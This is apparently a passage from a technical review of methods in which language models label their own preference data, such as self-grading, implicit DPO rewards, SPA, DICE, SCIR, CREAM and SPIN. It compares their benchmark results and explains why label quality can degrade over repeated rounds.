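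The same paper tested the five-point scores on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave the better answer a higher score in 17 to 50 percent of cases. They often gave both answers the same score, which earned no credit, so the low percentages do not mean that they consistently chose the worse answer. Size did not predict the result within this range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 31.9 percent, below the 35.3 percent of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

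Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the same model that improved so much in the Meta-Rewarding experiments. There it graded each answer eleven times, which broke many of the ties, and it chose its pairs from seven answers instead of four. It had also seen grading examples, though these seem to have helped little. The contrast suggests that a small model can tell good answers from bad better than its single score shows, and that repeated grading can recover part of this ability. This takes up to 385,000 gradings per round of 5,000 prompts.

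Xu, Liu and colleagues ask the model to write answers of a given quality instead of grading them. The model writes one answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves a 3, and the first is treated as chosen. In later rounds they raise the lower target to make the two answers harder to tell apart. Three rounds raised the LC win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 21.5 to 25.9 percent, and that of the instruction-tuned version from 30.4 to 34.5. These gains are modest, but both models improved in every round, which they did not do with self-grading. The method requires the model to write a worse answer on request, which may be easier than recognising one.

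*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports a more favourable result for small graders. On four benchmarks, including medical and scientific questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did almost as well when trained with itself as the judge as it did with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The method turns each judgement into denser rewards instead of relying on one score for the whole answer, so the result doesn't support using the five-point scale, but it does show that a very small model's judgements can contain a usable signal.

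The tests in *IPO* suggest the same. Instead of asking for a score, *IPO* asked the eight models whether each answer was suitable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" for the two answers. The models now ranked the better answer higher in 60 to 78 percent of cases. The prompts differed too, and an automatic search had selected them for each type of question, so the wording may explain some of the improvement. But a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so two answers almost never tie.

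## Reading preferences from the model's own probabilities

Before a model writes a grade, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The written grade discards most of that information, but a labelling method can use the probabilities directly. *IPO* asks the model a question and uses the probability it assigns to a one-word verdict. After DPO training, the question is unnecessary because the model's probabilities already imply a ranking of its answers.

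### The probability of "Yes"

*IPO* scores an answer by dividing the probability that the first token of the model's reply is "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In one example, correct code for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and a version broken by an extra line scored 0.35. The best and worst of four answers to each prompt form a training pair.

Self-grading had lowered the benchmark average of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The new labeller raised it from 50.8 to 54.4, slightly above the 53.1 reached with a separate reward model. This lead comes entirely from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as word counts. On the other four benchmarks, the model averaged 58.2 with the new labeller and 58.5 with the reward model. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 13.2 with the new labeller and 14.9 with the reward model. Each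 benchmark had only 500 questions and each model was trained once, so the two labellers look about equally good.

The method needs a prompt suited to the type of question. *IPO* uses different wording for chat, code, maths and safety, so the software has to sort questions by category first. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received prompts meant for other categories, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 78 to 58 percent. In maths it fell from 56 to 21 percent, so the model usually preferred the wrong solution. The models also had trouble detecting subtle differences between answers. On RM-Bench, a harder set of answer pairs, six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters chose the better answer in 51 to 57 percent of code pairs and 48 to 58 percent of maths pairs, where guessing would give 50. The separate reward model did no better on code (52 percent) but reached 65 percent on maths.

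### The implicit reward

The implicit reward is the expression for the reward from the derivation of DPO, without its constant:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is again the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. The missing constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that preference data leave the same constant undetermined. The implicit reward can therefore rank two answers to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether both are bad, and it can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

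Suppose a model has written two answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the current model | −120 | −95 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −126 | −99 |
| Log-probability ratio | +6 | +4 |
| Implicit reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The current model is about 72 billion times as likely to write B as A. This ratio is a poor measure of quality, because every extra token and every unusual word lowers an answer's probability. B is also far more probable under the reference model, and dividing by that model's probability removes most of the effect of length and word choice. Preference training made A about 400 times as probable as before and B about 55 times, so the implicit reward is higher for A. The two rewards differ by 0.2, which gives a confidence of only σ(0.2) = 0.55. Ordinary DPO would still train on A as the chosen answer, as if the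 confidence were 0.99. A different $\beta$ would change the confidence but not the label.

It may seem circular to train a model on its own implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that the model is already the best possible policy for that reward, given the same reference and the same $\beta$. A further round can still change the model because the reference moves. If the current model becomes the new reference and training fits the implicit reward exactly, the new probabilities are proportional to

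$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the log-probability ratios to the old reference double, from +6 and +4 to +12 and +8. The round pushes the model further in the direction of its earlier preference training, on prompts the earlier data didn't cover. It adds no new information about what people want, so it also strengthens any mistaken preference the model has learned.

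### SPA: spreading a small set of labels

Kim and colleagues built their method, Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), on this reward. They describe the labels on their 2,000 seed pairs as human, but the pairs come from UltraFeedback, and Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, list GPT-4 as that dataset's annotator. SPA therefore needs few outside labels, but in these experiments they came from a much stronger model. The procedure has four steps:

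1. DPO trains the SFT version of Mistral-7B on the seed pairs.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each new prompt, at a temperature of 0.7 and with at most 300 tokens per answer. The three rounds use 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts, with no repeats.
3. Software computes the implicit reward of both answers, always with the original SFT model as the reference. The answer with the higher reward becomes the chosen one.
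4. DPO continues from the current model, with a frozen copy of it as the reference for training, and softens the least certain labels. The updated model then returns to step 2.

The softening applies to the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest confidence. The loss for these pairs is $-[0.9\log p + 0.1\log(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the trained model's probability that the label is right. This loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, so training stops raising $p$ once it reaches 0.9.

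To find the doubtful pairs, Kim and colleagues estimate how a more strongly trained model would judge them. They take the scores that the trained model and the reference give to each possible next token, and extrapolate the difference between them:

$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds. The DPO loss already requires both sets of scores, so the check needs no extra passes through either model. The check starts after a fifth of the training steps, which makes sense because the trained model and the reference are identical at the beginning, so every pair has a confidence of 0.5.

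| Mistral-7B | LC | Raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback (Zephyr-7B) | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |
| Three rounds, self-grading | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| Three rounds, external reward model (PairRM) | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Three rounds, SPA without softening | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| Three rounds, full SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

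SPA nearly tripled the raw win rate that DPO reached on the seed pairs. The length-controlled (LC) win rate rose by a smaller factor because the answers also became longer. Both gains are well beyond sampling error, but the 0.13-point rise on MT-Bench is not. Within MT-Bench, the maths score fell and the coding score barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the labelling. Softening added about one point to each win rate, which could be chance, although Kim and colleagues call this improvement significant.

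The self-grading baseline gave two answers, marked A and B, to a copy of the SFT model fine-tuned on the seed pairs, and compared the probabilities of the two letters instead of using the five-point scale. Using probabilities instead of written grades therefore does not guarantee good labels. Kim and colleagues also tried updating this judge from the latest model, as SPA does, but the LC win rate after two rounds rose only from 9.49 to 9.74.

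PairRM is a demanding comparison on paper, since its developers trained it on about 500,000 pairs, including UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues suggest that it fell behind because it stayed fixed while the model's answers changed. They also compared labellers over a single round, starting each time from the same model after round 1 and leaving out the softening:

| Labels for round 2 | LC | Raw |
|---|---|---|
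| None (model after round 1) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, original SFT model as reference | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model as reference | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Current model's probability, no reference | 12.83 | 12.35 |

The raw win rate hardly rose without a reference model, as the example of answers A and B would suggest. It is less clear which reference to use, because the differences between the two versions are within sampling error. One reason to prefer the SFT model is that the implicit reward measured against it includes everything the model learned from the seed labels, while a comparison with the previous round's model captures only the most recent change. The LC lead over PairRM was just 1.5 points in this test, so PairRM labelled better than the three-round results suggest.

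The seed data matter a good deal. With three random samples of 2,000 pairs, the LC win rate after two rounds was 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38 percent, while the raw win rate stayed between 19.7 and 20.1. The first run is the main experiment, whose LC win rate was higher after two rounds than after three. With about 500 seed pairs, SPA reached only 10.36 percent, and with about 6,000 it reached 18.52. Kim and colleagues also tried the method without seed pairs, using Mistral-7B-Instruct as the current model and the pretrained Mistral-7B as the reference. The LC win rate rose from 10.14 to 11.59 percent, a gain that sampling error could explain.

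The method brought smaller benefits to other models. Each cell gives the LC win rate followed by the raw one:

| | Before | DPO on seed pairs | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.88 / 3.78 | 7.02 / 5.67 | 9.10 / 9.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.40 / 21.71 | 24.17 / 25.39 | 25.03 / 34.84 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | 26.51 / 21.41 | 27.70 / 22.12 | 28.77 / 24.14 |

For Phi-2, the raw gain over DPO is larger than sampling error would explain, but the LC gain of 2.1 points is less certain. Kim and colleagues report only one round for this model because more rounds brought no clear improvement, which they attribute to its size. The two larger models gained only about one LC point over DPO, so size can't be the whole explanation. Both had already been fine-tuned more thoroughly and may have had less to learn from 2,000 pairs.

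Labelling takes little compute compared with repeated grading. On four A6000 graphics cards, generating answers to 10,000 prompts took one to two hours, and computing the rewards took another one to two hours. A full SPA run over 58,000 prompts, including training, takes roughly 30 hours.

### DICE: starting from a fully trained model

SPA gets its first implicit reward from very few pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, instead started from Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proposed SPIN.) Their method, DICE, has the model write 16 answers to each prompt and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. It measures the reward against the model from one round earlier and corrects it for length.

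Chen and colleagues worried that a model trained only on its own labels would forget what it had learned from the original data. They therefore mixed some of the UltraFeedback pairs into each round, making up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. Each round used 9,600 pairs in total. The LC win rates were these:

| | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| After the original DPO | 12.7 | 18.2 |
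| More DPO on the original pairs, round 1 | 13.4 | 20.2 |
| More DPO on the original pairs, round 2 | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Self-grading, round 1 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| Self-grading, round 2 | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.7 | 27.6 |

DICE also raised the Arena-Hard scores, from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama, with Mistral Large as the judge. Longer training can't explain these gains, since further training on the original pairs helped Llama little and made Zephyr much worse. Self-grading on the five-point scale did worse than DICE for both models. Chen and colleagues suspect that such coarse scores can't separate answers that are all fairly good.

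Replay turned out to matter less than the choice of labeller. The table gives the higher of each model's LC win rates over two rounds:

| Share of original pairs | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| 10 percent | not tested | 27.6 |
| 25 percent | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| 50 percent | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| 75 percent | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| All | 13.4 | 22.5 |

The best mixture beat no replay by 1.8 points for Zephyr and 0.6 for Llama, but both differences are within sampling error. Chen and colleagues also chose each mixture by its AlpacaEval score, though the same mixtures did at least as well as any other on Arena-Hard. The evidence is clearer that too many old pairs limit the model's improvement. Without replay, Zephyr did not improve further in its second round, so a moderate share of old pairs may help sustain progress.

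Chen and colleagues compared the labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of them. A separate reward model trained from the same SFT model on the same data agreed on 62.4 percent, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6 percent. But the test pairs came from the DICE training set, which paired the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had scored best and worst for each prompt. The scores in each pair were therefore unusually far apart, and random pairs would have been a fairer test.

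### Comparison with a separate reward model

Developers who have enough preference pairs for DPO can also use them to train a separate reward model, with no extra labels. A reward model is the same kind of network as the language model, but its last layer outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. Lin and colleagues report that training on UltraFeedback with an A100 graphics card takes about 12 hours for a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 36 hours for one with 7 billion.

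Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on identical data, using Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally accurate, and the separate reward model did better in 52 percent of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model did better in more than 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less in the worst case. The average gap was 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma, 1.4 for the larger one and 3.2 for Mistral, so it doesn't depend on model size alone.

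A few points of accuracy can affect the trained model. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of Iterative DPO on Gemma-2B with each labeller and found a higher win rate with the separate reward model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, got a similar result over three rounds with Mistral-7B. The final LC win rates can be set beside those from SPA without softening:

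| | Model | Data for the separate reward model | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mistral-7B | About 500,000 pairs from several datasets | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Outside preference data | 14.2 | 15.9 |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma-2B | Same pairs as the implicit reward | 11.1 | 13.9 |

None of these gaps is large enough to be conclusive on its own. Only Lin and colleagues gave both labellers the same data, and Kim and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on their 2,000 seed pairs. Zhou and colleagues' first model had been through SFT but not DPO, which put the implicit reward at a disadvantage in round 1.

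*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports a better controlled test. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators, so the true preferences were known exactly. Both labellers started from the same SFT model, a Pythia with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and learned from the same pairs. The separate reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled answers. After three rounds with the separate model as the labeller, the larger Pythia won 72.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 63.3 percent after DPO on only the original pairs. That gap also includes any benefit from training on fresh answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the labeller alone.

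One explanation in the paper is that the implicit reward is less accurate because it is too flexible. It depends on the whole output layer, which has a set of parameters for every token in the vocabulary, while the separate model's scoring layer has only one set. When the labels were randomly flipped, only the implicit version could memorise them.

However, training on a separate reward model's judgments can fail when the original labels are noisy. With 45 percent of those labels flipped, three rounds of this training reduced the win rate to 11.3 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for DPO on the original pairs. The proposed remedy, DP3O, trains on the original pairs without generating new answers, and replaces their all-or-nothing labels with a mixture of the label and the separate model's estimated probability. DP3O reached 68.0 percent with clean labels and 39.9 percent with the noisy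 ones. The paper calls the clean result comparable to Iterative DPO, although it is almost 5 points lower. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for Iterative DPO. When DP3O used only estimated probabilities, those from the separate model gave a higher win rate than those from the implicit reward.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on the exact words of an answer. A separate reward model scores text from the network's internal representation of it, in which passages with similar meanings tend to be close together. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probability ratios of individual tokens. The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so training that makes "yes" more probable may make "certainly" less probable, even though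 both words express the same answer.

In a deliberately simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original replies perfectly. When they paraphrased the replies, the reward model remained perfect, but the implicit reward had learned which words to prefer and ranked only about 2 percent of pairs correctly. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained only four replies of each kind.

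With realistic data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the results were more mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was usually less accurate than the separate model on paraphrased or translated answers, but at least as accurate on maths and code. A change of subject therefore seems less harmful than a change of wording. The first self-labelled round usually involves a change of wording, because other models wrote the seed answers. In later rounds the model has already trained on its own wording, which may be one reason to keep updating the implicit reward, as SPA and DICE do.

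Razin and colleagues also argue that a model can learn to recognise a good answer without being able to write one, which contradicts a common explanation for why the implicit reward is harder to learn. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route itself. This is possible because the reward depends on how much training raises an answer's probability, and even a thousandfold increase can leave a correct answer too improbable for the model to write. In further tests, reward models trained to give a probability of "Yes" generalised much like separate reward models with a scoring layer. *IPO* uses the same kind of signal without training it, so it may share this advantage.

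### When a model's two labels disagree

A DPO-trained model can label a pair by self-grading or by its implicit reward, and the two labels should match if both are reliable. Zhou and colleagues checked this during three rounds of self-grading with Mistral-7B. The labels disagreed on 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5 percent of new pairs. They disagreed on 48 to 50 percent of pairs from the previous round, even though the model had just trained on them.

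One random labeller is enough to produce this much disagreement, since its labels will match any other labeller's about half the time, however accurate the other one is. Self-grading was probably the less accurate method. When it gave the two responses in a RewardBench pair different scores, it was right only about 50 percent of the time for this model and 60 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the implicit reward was more accurate. The disagreement is therefore strong evidence against self-grading with a model of this kind, but little evidence either way about the implicit reward.

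Zhou and colleagues proposed a remedy called Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), which trains only on pairs where the implicit reward and the model's self-grading agree. If the implicit reward is right 70 percent of the time, self-grading is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54 percent of pairs and are right on 78 percent of those. If self-grading is no better than chance, the filter discards half the pairs without making the remaining labels more accurate. Both labels also come from the same network, so they may share errors that comparing them cannot reveal.

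SCIR therefore also tries to improve the labellers during training. The model compares two answers rather than grading them. It does this under four prompts, which combine two wordings with both orders of the answers, and the software averages the resulting probabilities. When either labeller is more than 70 percent confident, an extra loss term pulls the other's prediction towards its own. Another term rewards confident predictions, because otherwise the two labellers could agree by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. The software recomputes the labels at every training step using the latest version of the model.

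In each round, Mistral-7B wrote answers to 4,000 prompts. The LC win rates compare SCIR with DPO on labels from a single source:

| Labeller | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Separate reward model (8 billion) | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| SCIR | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

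For Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR raised the LC win rate from 22.1 to 35.0 percent, while self-grading raised it only to 24.0. Neither method changed accuracy on GSM8K much. On RewardBench, the labels on which SCIR's two labellers agreed were more accurate than either labeller's labels alone, so the extra loss term did not merely train them to make the same mistakes.

It is less clear which part of SCIR produced the gain. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round several times, leaving out one component each time. Without the loss term that aligns the labellers, the LC win rate was 22.7 percent, and without the agreement filter it was 22.4. Both are within sampling error of the full method's 24.9 and well above the 18.5 percent at the start of that round. Every run began from a model that had already been through two rounds of full SCIR, so the experiment can't show how much either component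 contributed in those rounds. CREAM uses the same implicit reward, but checks whether its rankings stay consistent between rounds.

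## What happens over repeated rounds

A model that trains on its own labels gets no new information about what makes an answer good. It can still improve if it judges answers more reliably than it generates them, because training then shifts probability towards answers it already rates highly. How long the improvement lasts depends on the labels, which come from a model that changes each round.

### Why a model can learn from its own labels

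The room for improvement is known as the generation-verification gap, which is the difference in average quality between the answers a model selects from its own samples and all its samples. One version of this gap grows steadily with pretraining compute, so small models probably have less to gain from their own labels than large ones.

If a model solves 60 percent of a set of maths problems and, as a labeller, accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.16) = 77 percent of the accepted answers are correct. That is 17 points above its original accuracy. If training taught the model to reproduce this selection exactly, its accuracy would rise to 77 percent.

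The result of the second round depends on what kind of errors the labeller makes. If its errors are random each time, the same filter raises accuracy again, to 88 percent. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round changes nothing, because the model already writes only answers the labeller accepts, including the 23 percent that are wrong. Real labellers probably fall in between. The mistakes that survive one round are the ones the labeller is most likely to miss in the next, so gains should shrink even if the labeller gets no worse.

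### The theory of sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of this process, which it calls sharpening. It starts from the fact that a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may be very hard. For example, a model might begin its answer with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent. After "Yes" it chooses evenly between two explanations, so each complete "Yes" answer has a probability of 0.3. After "No" it always gives the same explanation, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, starts with "Yes" and so misses the "No" answer, which is the most probable overall.

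The theory uses the simplest possible self-generated score, the log-probability of the whole answer under the original model, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Putting this score into the same KL-penalised objective from which DPO is derived gives an optimal model of the form

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting $\beta = 1$ changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and setting $\beta = 0.5$ changes them to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Once an answer's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always produces it.

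Sharpening helps only if a model's most probable answers also tend to be its best. If the first of the three answers is wrong, the same training raises the probability of the mistake from 0.5 to 0.78. Once nearly all the probability is on the answer that the original model rated highest, further rounds with the same score change almost nothing.

Another limit is coverage, meaning how much probability the original model gives to its top answer $y^*$. Huang and colleagues measure it as

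$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

and prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows roughly in proportion to this value. If the top answer has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the value is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, almost entirely because of the harder prompts. Five samples would include the top answer to one of those prompts only about 5 percent of the time. Long chat answers make the requirement look hopeless, since any exact wording is extremely improbable, but a relaxed version of the theory also accepts answers that are nearly as probable as the best.

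SFT on the most probable of many samples comes close to this theoretical minimum. The DPO-style method in the paper needs only two samples per prompt, but its guarantee requires the top answer to be clearly more probable than every other answer. If the top answer is at least $1 + \gamma$ times as probable as any other, the bound on the number of samples grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so it is a hundred times larger for a lead of 10 percent than for a lead of 100 percent. This method also fits the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO uses only their order.

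Repeated sampling can sometimes avoid the coverage limit. Huang and colleagues analyse an online method that samples from the updated model and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. For some simple classes of model, this method needs exponentially fewer samples than SFT on the original model's answers. Ordinary Iterative DPO has no such bonus, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The experiments support the main assumption for problems with definite answers. Huang and colleagues had seven models, most of them small, write 50 answers to each question and picked the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding for only some. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases more samples made the result worse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sometimes performed too poorly for its probabilities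 to be a useful guide, and GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school maths because its most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

They then trained two models on their own most probable answers. The gains are relative to the original model's accuracy with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2 ± 2.4 |
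| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6 |

These figures are probably optimistic. Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had looked promising without training, tuned the training settings, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. For Mistral-7B, accuracy first dropped sharply and took about 90 percent of training to recover. The experiments show that a model can learn from responses it selected itself, but they covered only one round of SFT and so don't show whether this continues over repeated rounds.

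For chat, an answer's plain probability is a weaker guide to its quality. When Kim and colleagues labelled pairs by the current model's probability without a reference model, the raw win rate hardly rose. In principle, the theory allows any self-generated score, including grades and implicit rewards, but its guarantees apply to the log-probability. They also assume a fixed score, whereas in most iterative methods the labeller changes along with the model.

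### When the labels deteriorate

Wang and colleagues tested a changing labeller in their work on CREAM. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples. In each round of preference training, the model wrote five answers to each of roughly 9,600 prompts, ranked them by implicit reward, and trained on the best and worst. Most prompts came from the training sets of the five tests used for evaluation, without their answers. The tests cover science, everyday and social knowledge, and school maths. As a comparison, a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers provided the labels. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

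| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2, outside labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3, outside labels | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Given the size of the test sets, the standard error of each average is roughly half a point. Plain self-rewarding therefore made no clear difference to Llama 3 in two rounds, but it made Llama 2 clearly worse. The outside labels raised Llama 2's accuracy by almost 10 points, so its samples contained plenty of answers worth learning from, but its own labels did not identify them.

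The rankings were unstable. When Wang and colleagues had two successive versions of Llama 3 rank the same five answers, the versions agreed on both the best and the worst answer in 3 percent of cases after the first round and 12 percent after the second. Two random rankings would agree this way 5 percent of the time. The plain method still treats every label as certain, even when two answers are equally good.

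Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges if each training step finds the exact minimum of its loss. But the loss measures how well the model fits its own labels, and a model can fit those labels perfectly while its answers get worse.

### CREAM: comparing successive rankings

CREAM reduces the confidence of the labels when successive models disagree. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the five answers, and CREAM measures their agreement with Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

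For example, the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, and the previous model ranks them B, C, A, E, D. Five answers make ten pairs, and the rankings disagree about three of them (A and B, A and C, D and E). Kendall's tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The software converts this to a consistency rate between 0 and 1, which here is

$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2} = \frac{0.4 + 1}{2} = 0.7$$

It then averages the rates for all prompts. If the average is also 0.7, the loss for each pair gives a weight of 0.7 to the original label and 0.3 to the reversed one:

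$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70 percent preference for the chosen answer, so training stops widening the margin there. SPA softens labels similarly, but only for the pairs whose labels are least certain. CREAM applies the same weight to every pair in a round, including those on which both models agree completely. It therefore makes training more cautious overall but doesn't separate reliable pairs from unreliable ones.

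The benefit was clearest over a longer run with Llama 3:

| Round of preference training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

With CREAM, accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds and then fell by about a point. With plain self-rewarding, it fell by more than 12 points from its peak, and the drop accelerated. On GSM8K alone, accuracy with plain self-rewarding fell from 78.0 percent after the first round to 59.3 percent after the fifth. CREAM prevented most of the decline but did not produce lasting improvement.

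Agreement between rankings is a less certain explanation for the result. In the first round there is no earlier preference-trained model, so CREAM compares the current ranking with one based on the initial model's plain probabilities. The average consistency rate listed for this round is 0.39. Wang and colleagues call that acceptable, but any value below 0.5 gives more weight to the reversed label. Taken literally, this rate means the first round trained Llama 3 to slightly prefer the answers it had ranked worst, yet its accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

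Other ways of making training gentler also helped. After two rounds, multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave 81.32 percent, penalizing large preference margins gave 81.81, and using a fixed consistency rate chosen by hand gave 81.29. CREAM did better, at 83.37. Its lead over the fixed rate is surprising because CREAM also uses a single number for each round. Either changing that number from one round to the next matters a great deal, or differences between training runs account for part of the lead.

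Labels can also be consistent but wrong, since a labeller that always prefers the same kind of bad answer would be perfectly consistent. In the second round the consistency rate was 0.92, at which CREAM is nearly ordinary DPO, yet the models tested ranked no more than about 70 percent of pairs correctly. When Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the outside labeller, Llama 2's accuracy after one round was 50.2 percent, compared with 48.8 percent when they used the previous model. Llama 3 scored about the same either way, which suggests that the previous model is a useful check mainly when the model is already fairly good.

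### Why SPIN-type training becomes unstable

SPIN avoids self-labelling by always preferring the dataset's answer to the model's own. But as the model learns to imitate the dataset over successive rounds, the two answers in each pair become more alike, and the model has less to learn from them.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case in which the answers are identical. The SPIN loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios. When the answers are identical, this difference is always zero, so the loss is ln 2 (about 0.693) for every setting of the parameters and does nothing to stop the model from changing.

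The two answers in a pair are more often differently worded but about equally good than identical, which is rare. Training on such a pair still pushes the model towards one wording and away from the other. With unlimited pairs, these pushes would cancel out once the model matched the dataset, but with a finite number they leave random distortions that carry over into the next round.

In the experiments on SPACE, SPIN's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard tests peaked in the second round and then fell. Chen and colleagues had reported small gains up to the fourth round, but they used a larger $\lambda$ in that round, which made the updates smaller. The two results are compatible if later rounds improve the model only when they change it very little.

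SPACE replaces the comparison with two separate classifications. The model learns to identify each answer as coming from the dataset or from its previous version, using the log-probability ratio $r(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$ as the score. With one generated answer for each dataset answer, the loss is

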